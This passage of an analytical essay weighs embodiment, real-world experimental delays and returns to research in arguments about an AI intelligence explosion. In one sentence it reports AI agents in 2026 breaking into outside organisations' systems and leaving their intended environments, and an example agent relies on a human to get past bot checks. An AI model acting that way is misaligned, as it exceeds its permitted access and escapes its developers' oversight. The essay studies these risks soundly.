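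Jaeger gives three reasons. First, living things make themselves, which biologists call autopoiesis. A cell produces the proteins and membranes it consists of, and its first goal, to stay alive, comes from within, whereas a program gets its goals from people. Second, a cell has no separate hardware and software, because its DNA codes for the enzymes that read and copy DNA. Engineers design computers to keep the two apart so that any program can run on any machine, and a robot's sensors and motors don't change this. Third, organisms live in what he calls a large world, where problems are vague and information is scarce or misleading. An algorithm operates in a small world of its code and data, where someone has already defined every problem.

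Good's argument doesn't require programs to have goals of their own, which Jaeger says they lack. It requires machines that can design better machines, and a company can supply the goal. The large world is a bigger difficulty for an intelligence explosion, because research involves deciding which of many vague questions to pursue. By 2026, AI had some ability of this kind. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to discover what counted as winning. Jaeger could answer that a designer had fixed the winning condition in advance, and that an industry or a hospital has no such designer.

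Jaeger also concluded that an autonomous general AI running free outside its computational environment was "an extremely unlikely scenario". The AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 got out of their intended environment even though they weren't general intelligences in his sense and their goals came from tests that people had set them. So a lack of natural agency isn't enough to keep a program where its developers want it.

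### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan offer a compromise in which intelligence needs grounding, but a body is only one way to get it. A symbol is grounded if it has a consistent connection to something outside the symbol system. They define embodiment as presence in the physical world but don't count the computer's hardware, because the same program gives the same results on any machine.

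They collect five established definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's, and extract four properties that would together satisfy all five: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Then they ask what each property requires.

On one view, prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics, but motivation does, because a system has to rank some states of the world above others and symbols alone don't supply a ranking. An agent must also act and see what changes to understand causes, and it needs to know which results were good to learn from experience. All of this requires an environment with consistent rules, but the environment can be digital, as it is for programs that learn chess or search for new algorithms.

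Ma and Narayanan give the example of a language model with tools and a memory that browses the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or charge for access to small programs, then compare the returns and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human moves the money, gets past bot checks and otherwise only follows instructions.

The example shows that an agent can do a lot without a body of its own, but this agent relies on a human who has a bank account and an identity and can walk into an office. An AI would probably operate this way in practice. The embodiment objection is less serious because people can be hired, but part of the work then goes at human speed.

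Ma and Narayanan also reply to critics who say that digital environments carry too little information. They point out that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if they are frequent enough, and that human senses have limited resolution. This shows that a computer could represent what a person sees and feels, but it doesn't address Heylighen's objection, which was about how much information about the world reaches the system.

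Ma and Narayanan concede that bodily experience may be the only practical way to get physical intuition. AI systems have learned some physics, such as how objects fall, from images alone, but learning from recordings is extremely inefficient compared with having a body. Computers have long been good at chess and bad at picking things up, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Ma and Narayanan even expect AI to arise first in embodied form, an odd concession in 2026, when the most capable systems are language models.

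If grounding is enough, an AI in a sealed data centre would still have some, because exact checks on programs and proofs count as grounded feedback. It would be well grounded in software and mathematics but poorly grounded in nearly everything else. Reed reaches the same boundary by arguing from Goodhart's law.

### What language models did to the three claims

Language models have made it hard to argue that intelligence by definition requires a body. Systems without bodies have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and have raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. Critics can still deny, as Jaeger does, that this is real intelligence, but their definition then doesn't affect how fast such systems will improve or what they will be able to do. Yudkowsky responded that people who don't want to call the difference an intelligence gap can call it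 what they like.

The claim that a mind needs a body to develop intelligence survives in a weaker form. Language models had no bodies, but they learned from text written by people who did. Many researchers think that text alone can't give a model any understanding of what words refer to. Others disagree, and Ma and Narayanan cite a finding that language models form internal representations of space and time that work like simple maps. Either way, this second-hand bodily experience was enough to produce very capable systems.

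Second-hand experience is limited, though, because the text records only what people have found out so far. To go well beyond them in chemistry or management, an AI needs results that nobody has written down. It can produce such results in mathematics by thinking, but in most other fields someone has to run experiments or observe the world.

Whether an AI needs a body to use its intelligence depends on the task. It can write software, break into a computer or talk to a donor through a network connection. It needs a robot or a person to do the physical part of operating on a patient or repairing a turbine. The claim that using intelligence requires a body is therefore the strongest of the three, but it holds only for particular kinds of work. It doesn't support the idea that intelligence itself is impossible without a body.

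Heylighen's 2012 expectations have a mixed record. He thought intelligence was rooted in a high-bandwidth exchange with the world through senses and muscles, but the most capable systems of 2026 got most of their ability from stored text rather than physical action. Five years after his paper, AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go in conditions much like those of a brain in a vat. Since 2024, the fastest progress has come from reasoning models, which developers train heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check.

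His Global Brain prediction held up better than his brain-in-a-vat argument. Language models exist because billions of people and computers spent decades filling the internet with text, so a network of humans and machines did supply the raw material. But he expected superhuman intelligence to remain spread across that network, whereas a language model is a file that one company owns and can run in its own data centre.

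His prediction that closed self-improvement will stall is untested, because nobody has run AI development without outside input. AI companies keep adding chips, data and engineers, and they learn from each model's users before training the next one.

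## How much does learning from the real world slow an AI down?

AI companies give their systems outside input, so the practical dispute is over how long that input takes to arrive and how much of the wait a more capable AI could avoid.

### Descriptions of work and records of work

Reed argues that AI companies mostly have the wrong kind of text. Programmers publish their code, so the internet contains the work itself, but for most other jobs it contains descriptions and advice. Reed thinks a model that could predict every word of a politician's biography would still have learned little about how to become president. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write compellingly about Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy advice, but Reed says Claude isn't great at playing it.

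Reed thinks more efficient learning wouldn't help where there are no examples to learn from. He asks how far AI would have got in programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that progress would have been painful and taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are now where programming would have been without the internet.

His point about missing examples is sound for an AI sealed in a data centre, but an AI that starts a job gets its first example the same day. How fast it then improves depends on how much it learns from each example, so efficient learning still matters. Descriptions help too. Medical students read about diseases before they see patients, and they would presumably need to see many more patients if they didn't.

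### Preferences that nobody has acted on yet

Reed argues, more speculatively, that some data can't be simulated even in principle, an idea he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people reveal what they want by what they buy, and until they can buy a product, the information about whether they want it doesn't exist anywhere. An AI in a data centre therefore can't work out which products will succeed, however intelligent it is. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a strategy game that takes about twelve hours. He plans for weeks before each game, and by about the fifth minute his plan has almost no predictive value.

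Markets do differ from chemistry in this way. Whether a molecule sticks to a protein is a fact before anyone measures it, so a good enough simulation could predict it, while next year's house prices depend on decisions that people haven't made yet. But a business only needs to guess better than its competitors, who lack the same information. Reed's opponents couldn't see the future either, yet one of them won. Hayek's point limits how well anyone can do in a market, but it doesn't show that an AI would do no better than people.

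### How far ahead anyone can see

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a related argument about reasoning in general. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at theorem proving, programming and chess, but he expects diminishing returns in open environments such as markets, weather and societies, because reliable information is scarce there and more thinking can't replace it. An AI with good crime statistics could predict roughly where and when crime is likely, but not who will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on people's moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances.

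In 2016, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a similar case, which Kaj Sotala discusses in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Lawrence argued that uncertainty grows as a forecast reaches further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. For example, if the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

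Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best volunteers, the "superforecasters", beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Their better judgement also let them predict events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away.

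The superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects, which counts against Reed's claim that skill comes from practice in each field. But they did get a score for every forecast, which most people who make predictions don't. Sotala also cites a 1992 review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau that supports Reed. It found that weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers perform badly. The first group repeats similar tasks and soon learns whether it was right. An AI that replaced one parole officer would get no better feedback than the officer did, but an AI that worked in every parole office could pool the results.

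### What Amdahl's law allows

In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains when engineers speed up only part of it. The same calculation applies to research:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. For example, a ten-year project might include two years of experiments that can't be hurried. If an AI does the other eight years of work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 years. Even if the AI does that work instantly, the project still takes two years, so it is only five times as fast overall.

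| Share of time that can't be shortened | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Rest infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

AI could fit a year of a field's progress into a month only if the field normally spends at most a twelfth of its time, about 8%, waiting for real-world results. Pure mathematics easily meets that condition, but drug development doesn't, because AI can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

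Amdahl's law assumes the amount of waiting stays the same. Researchers can often reduce it by running experiments side by side or by choosing them better. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 months on average. A company with 1,000 lab benches could finish in one month. If the test works on mixtures, a researcher with a single bench could finish in ten months by testing half of the remaining compounds together each month.

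Neither method removes all the waiting. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra lab benches go unused. Choosing experiments well takes judgement that AI may not have. *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in AI-run research, warns that AI agents readily propose plausible plans, but that carrying out an uninformative one can waste weeks.

Some evidence suggests that AI already chooses well what to test in protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment in which Claude models designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor relaying Anthropic's figures, laboratory tests confirmed 354 of 1,320 designs and found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the setup, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. At the typical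 rate, the laboratory would have had to test about 2,400 to 3,500 designs to find as many. If the comparison is fair, Claude cut the laboratory work by about half or a little more. But success rates also depend on how difficult the targets are, so the true reduction could be smaller.

### Evidence from biology laboratories

Knowing about laboratory work doesn't guarantee success at it, even with advice from a capable AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, which had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks.

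Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

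Only some of the difficulties were physical. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques performed. But in the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials, and a better model could correct those errors without having hands. The trial also tested novices working alone with AI models that are now more than a year old, so it doesn't show how well a 2026 model would do with trained technicians carrying out its instructions.

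In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents searched DNA data for 21 hours, and that Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Nobody has yet established what the system does. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that human scientists carried out the laboratory experiments.

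The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. In a New York Times article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said he had shared unpublished drafts with Claude and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists couldn't see them. Mestre said he couldn't be sure that his work had played a part.

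Even if Claude made the discovery independently, it sped up only the search. Other people had collected the DNA from oceans and soil and run the 2022 experiment that showed which RNA molecules an infected microbe produces. If the search takes two months of a four-year project, doing it in a day shortens the whole project by only about 4%. A larger speed-up would require AI to shorten the work of finding out what the enzymes do.

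### When the simulator is wrong

An accurate simulation would avoid the wait for physical experiments, but it is hard to know when a simulation is accurate. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether AI agents can cope with a simulator that leaves out some of the physics.

Each agent has to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat, and how quickly it loses heat to the air. It sees the results of one heating experiment and can design four more. It also gets a simulator, which may leave out features of the plate such as a glued joint inside it. For each property, it then reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In one example with a hidden joint, the simulator could match the measurements almost perfectly, but only with a conductivity that was 12% too low.

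When the simulator lacked some of the physics, seven of the nine models were badly overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value only 20 to 62% of the time. The true value fell within GPT-6 Astra's ranges 94% of the time and within Claude Fable 5.2's ranges 99% of the time. These two models designed experiments in which the missing physics mattered little, such as heating the plate gently, so their estimates were still accurate.

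Several of the models that misjudged the properties still predicted a further measurement within their stated range every time, so an AI that judged the simulator only by such predictions might have kept trusting it. This supports Reed's warning about automated researchers working from simulations, but the two best models show that an AI can sometimes work around a flaw that nobody has pointed out.

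Extra thinking also helped some models learn more from the same number of experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 scored more than ten times higher at its highest effort settings, even though it could still design only four experiments, so its reasoning had evidently not reached diminishing returns at the default setting. Older models gained nothing from extra effort.

In *Import AI 482*, Clark sees the results as another sign that AI-driven science is arriving. He co-founded the company that makes one of the two successful models, so he has an interest in saying so, but the work comes from a US national laboratory. A more serious limitation is that the "real" plate is also a simulation, with the missing physics included, so the experiments take no physical time. The flaws are also well known, and an expert would think to check for them, whereas in a real laboratory the missing physics might be undiscovered.

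### Robots and automated laboratories

Some of the delay in laboratory work comes from people and schedules rather than physical limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a chemical analysis that Claude completed in 25 minutes. A chemist needs roughly 30 to 60 minutes for such a sample, but the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. The analysis itself can't have required most of that time.

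Automated laboratories could remove much of this delay. Adaptyv Bio, which tested Claude's protein designs, says its machines run experiments many times faster and more cheaply than scientists working by hand. Both people and AI agents can send it designs online. Clark's newsletter also describes Petrichor, a start-up that wants AI models to order biology experiments as easily as they search the web. Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory, where it is studying whether AI can control robots with little human help, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

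These laboratories suit standard procedures on small samples. They can run overnight, but that doesn't make cells divide faster. Most physical work is also less predictable than moving liquid between tubes.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, calls progress in robotics "a slow grind" in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay on what he thinks would slow an intelligence explosion. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI makes AI research many times faster within a few years. Unlike a game of Go, the physical world keeps changing as equipment wears out and surroundings shift, so Lambert expects a robot's model to need constant retraining just to keep performing as well. He also thinks AI research depends on messy work with data and on lucky discoveries. For example, his team found that a small set of examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also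 made it better at mathematics and reasoning.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who considers a software intelligence explosion likely, answered in the comments. He argued that superhuman AI researchers could work out how to handle real-world tasks even if people would have needed a long time, since an AI that surpasses people at all of AI research also surpasses them at the messy parts.

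Greenblatt's answer is strongest where robots lack a good learning method. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) thinks this is mostly the case in robotics. People with very little training can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware can't be the main obstacle. Developers have to record robots picking up dishes in a thousand different homes only because the models learn much less efficiently than people.

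Patel nevertheless finds it implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could invent a better learning method. That seems hasty, because an inventor doesn't need the ability that the invention has. The people who designed AlphaGo Zero couldn't play Go at its level. But factories would still have to build robots, and someone would have to test the new method on them in places where things wear out and break. Greenblatt's answer is stronger on how an AI could learn from the world than on how long each lesson would take.

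### Learning on the job

Patel expects real-world experience to cause an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one. In what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", copies of an AI take different jobs across the economy, learn from them as employees do, and send what they learn back to a shared model. He had already described the idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in 2025, and said it could happen even without AI that builds its own successors. It requires continual learning, the ability to keep learning after initial training ends. In December 2025, he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

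An AI running as many copies could gather an enormous amount of experience. A million copies working around the clock would put in 24 million hours a day, or 12,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. If Reed's "tens of billions of hours" means 20 billion, a million copies would reach it in a little over two years, and ten million in about twelve weeks. This assumes that an hour of an AI's experience teaches as much as an hour of human work, which may be far too generous for a job the AI does badly.

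If a decision's results take a year to appear, an AI can't learn from them in a day, no matter how many copies of it are running. Large-scale deployment works best for tasks with quick results. For example, a company with a billion users could learn within hours which of two explanations people prefer. But on these tasks, the AI may also learn to please users instead of helping them.

Patel also expects diminishing returns from adding more copies. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He suggests the gains might follow a power law. If the error rate fell in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power −0.1, going from a thousand copies to a million would only halve the error rate. He also doesn't expect the first company with continual learning to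 get far ahead of its rivals, because they would soon work out how to copy the method.

Customers also have to let the company learn from their work. After Anthropic's enzyme announcement, Mestre began winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models, although he had no proof that Anthropic had used his data. Other customers with valuable secrets may be just as cautious, which supports Reed's claim that the owners of such records have bargaining power.

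The blogger Zvi replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that AI could transform the economy without continual learning, because people would develop new ways of working that use what the models can already do. That may be right about the economic effects, but it doesn't explain how the models would acquire skills that nobody has recorded.

Learning from deployment would also make safety testing harder. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, argues that it will blur the line between training and deployment, which current safety rules depend on. If a model keeps changing after release, people may be using a different version from the one the company tested.

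### How fast could biology go?

Some people who expect very powerful AI take these delays seriously. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what would still limit it. The website *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* summarizes five limits from the essay: slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human resistance and the laws of physics. According to a passage reproduced in *Anthropic's Economic Index Findings*, many experiments have to be done in sequence, so a project such as curing cancer might have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

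Amodei still rejected the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He expected AI to direct people and run experiments, in addition to analysing data. AI for Less Suffering quotes his estimate that powerful AI could make biological discoveries at least ten times as fast and achieve "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years".

By Amdahl's law, a process can become ten times faster only if at most a tenth of the time it now takes cannot be shortened. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means four, that is a 25-fold speed-up, and at most 4% of the time could be impossible to shorten.

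Both estimates therefore assume that AI can remove most of the waiting in current research as well as speed up the thinking. The protein experiment makes this look feasible for designing molecules, where a laboratory can test many candidates at once. Studies of ageing or of a drug's long-term effects are much harder to shorten. To speed those up tenfold, researchers would need early signs that reliably predict the later results, and they would have to wait for those results at least once to find out whether a sign is reliable.

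## Do the arguments apply to AI that only speeds up AI research?

AI research involves much less waiting than biology. A new training method is a computer program that can be tested in a data centre, and the result is ready when the run ends. Nobody has to grow cells, recruit patients or build a robot. Some of the feedback is also exact, because a computer can measure how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on, how fast it runs and how much memory it uses. AI systems that took over this work could therefore improve their own software for many rounds without a body and with little contact with the outside world.

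Reed treats programming as an exception to his argument, and Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at programming and theorem proving. But an intelligence explosion would still require AI research to speed up faster than new improvements get harder to find. The result would also matter much less if the AI became good only at AI research.

### The returns parameter

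Forethought uses an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month to explain how progress depends on whether research capacity grows faster than problems get harder. After two papers, the AI's software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and an infinite number of them would take eight months in total.

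Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. Improvements get harder to find in both cases.

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double the software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. But twice as many AIs are now available to do it, which halves the time:

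time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes one month, the formula gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold improvement | Time to a 1,000-fold improvement | Time to infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 31 months | 85 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 9.9 months | 4.5 years | Never |
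| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months | Never |
| 1.3 | 0.85 times | 3.7 months | 5.4 months | 6.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.8 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Even at r = 0.7, where progress keeps slowing, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the current yearly improvement from software, hardware and spending combined. The 30-fold improvement would come when AI could already do all of AI research, so a feedback loop that keeps slowing could still be dangerous.

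The one-month starting point is a guess. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months. It expects full automation to cut that to a month or two, because the chips that trained a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it once training ends. However, the first AI able to do all of this research might need thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people.

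The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they duplicate some of each other's work. If twice as many researchers get only 1.6 times as much done, then at r = 1.3 each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, so growth gradually slows instead of exploding. Estimates of r that simply count researchers already include some of this loss, so subtracting all of it again would count part of it twice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI. According to the report's title, limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research.

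### How large is r?

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought collects Epoch AI's central estimates for several fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of practice that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

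Of these, Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, but the plausible range for r there is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't show whether r is above 1. For language models, Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A preliminary analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

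Forethought then makes three adjustments. It raises the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as software that lets a model use tools. It allows up to another factor of two for new abilities, which efficiency figures don't capture. That gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Finally, it lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, because researchers' computing power grew every year while they made past software improvements, and it wouldn't grow in a software intelligence explosion.

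If r is in that range, the formula implies that a thousandfold improvement could take anywhere from three months to 85 years. The adjustments are based on judgement rather than measurement, and they are as large as the quantity they adjust. The underlying efficiency figures record how much computing a system needs to reach a certain test score, so if the score is a poor proxy for ability, r will be wrong too.

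### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has adequately supported the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. He is addressing a strong version, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence. He points out that a famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

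Besides the gap between computing power and intelligence, Thorstad gives three reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical resources run out. As evidence that ideas get harder to find, he cites drug research, where American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more people and money into the research.

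The chip example also supports the other side. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, and if the industry needed 18 times as much effort to keep up that pace, effort doubled about four times. That implies an r of about 5, and Forethought quotes similar estimates for graphics chips. Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of performance. If the chips could have done the research, these returns would have been more than enough for an explosion. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders already account for ideas getting harder to find in their models, so the disagreement is about how quickly that happens. Drug development suggests that the rate can differ greatly between fields.

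To illustrate bottlenecks, he describes an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest can't, so the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. But at ten times the present pace, a decade of AI progress would fit into a year, which is enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Ord likewise warns that a fixed tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers even if the curve kept its shape.

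The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought's Tom Davidson separate the weak version from the strong one and argue that the sceptics' objections have much less force against the weak one. They also defend the strong version, using efficiency data and their own growth model. In an interview on Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad discusses why people retreat to weaker versions when challenged. He has a point when someone argues for the weak version and then draws conclusions that require godlike machines. But the weak version was never a fallback for people worried about the next few years, because they are worried about a tenfold speed-up.

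Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. A critic objected that each new human researcher brings different ideas, training and background, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and think of new ideas, and that a company hiring from a limited pool of talent also gets less from each new employee. The critic accepted this for a couple of copies, but said that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would have all her blind spots. That seems right, and the problem would be far worse with a million copies.

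Thorstad has a better objection to Chalmers's claim that a more intelligent system can design proportionately more intelligent successors. Chalmers cites Alan Turing, who was only modestly more able than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, because some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer.

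None of this shows that growth would stop soon. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all of AI research. Training that AI will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses as a person grows up, which suggests that much better training methods exist.

### Does research run out of computing power?

A software intelligence explosion would have plenty of researchers but a fixed number of chips for their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about fewer experiments. If σ is near zero, extra researchers are useless without more chips, just as extra bus drivers are useless without more buses.

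The standard formula shows how much the answer depends on σ. Suppose researchers and chips start out equally important, the amount of research labour rises a thousandfold, and the number of chips stays the same:

| σ | Research output grows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | Not at all |

At σ = 0.5, research output could at most double, however many researchers the company added. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when half of the work can't go any faster.

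Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their baseline model suggests that research labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the scale of the best models, and it puts σ at about zero, in which case extra researchers alone may achieve very little. They warn that they had limited data on research computing and wages, and they plan randomised trials to get a better estimate.

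The two models differ because better software reduces the computation needed for some experiments but not others. If training a model like GPT-3 takes half as much computation as before, researchers can run that experiment twice as often on the same chips. But if they need to test a method on the largest model they can train, each test takes the same large amount of computing time, however efficient the software becomes.

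Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around this. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on prompting and tool use, which need few large experiments. Still, OpenAI was predicting how a known recipe would scale, and it is harder to tell from a small test whether an unfamiliar recipe will keep its advantage in a large model.

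Forethought raises another difficulty with its own estimates. Researchers may have progressed so fast partly because each new generation of hardware let them try new algorithms. With fixed hardware, they would soon use up the easy discoveries at one scale and have no larger scale to move on to. This and the need for large experiments seem to me the most serious obstacles to a software explosion, because more intelligence doesn't obviously remove either.

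### The time each round takes

Training a leading model can take months, and an AI can't use its successor's abilities until the successor exists. Forethought thinks companies could shorten training as their methods improve. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to make the model better. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

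Ord doubts that anyone can keep shortening the loop. Some rounds of improvement take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that connects it to its tools. But that software is a small part of the system, and he expects these gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Better training methods take months to develop and test, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

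A minimum time per round doesn't rule out very fast growth. At r = 1.3, if the first doubling takes a month, the tenth takes about a week. If no round can take less than a week and each round doubles the software, the growth rate then stops rising, but software still improves a thousandfold every ten weeks. Ord thinks a similar pattern is plausible, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a fast but constant rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and levels off as the system approaches some limit.

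Ord also objects to relying on r, because estimates of it come from a limited stretch of past progress, while whether growth heads for infinity depends on the entire future curve. A feedback loop's returns can strengthen or weaken over time. He would treat current returns as limited evidence and would also have AI companies report how long their rounds of improvement take. Thorstad makes much the same complaint about Chalmers's example of Turing. But the infinite future hardly matters for a forecast about the next few years, and measurements of current returns are more useful there than either of them suggests.

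### More copies or more kinds of work

Ord points out that many recent models describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence. They start with an AI that can do research as well as a person and estimate how many copies the chips can run. He calls the result a "labour explosion". The models may understate what would happen, because the AI could also make itself more intelligent, but they leave out how an AI becomes able to do all of the research.

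*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of progress separately. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on each other, so a surplus of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In the simple case of Amdahl's law, halving the human share doubles the maximum speed-up. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it may make an explosion look easier than it is.

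In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways better algorithms affect the search for further ones. Existing algorithms can directly make the next discovery easier or harder, and better algorithms also produce a more capable AI, which then does better research. The loop sustains itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by at least 1%. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loops haven't reached that point but are getting stronger. They warn that the gain from more capable AI could weaken if people still have to do some of the research, or if chips run short for experiments, for training or for running the AI researchers themselves.

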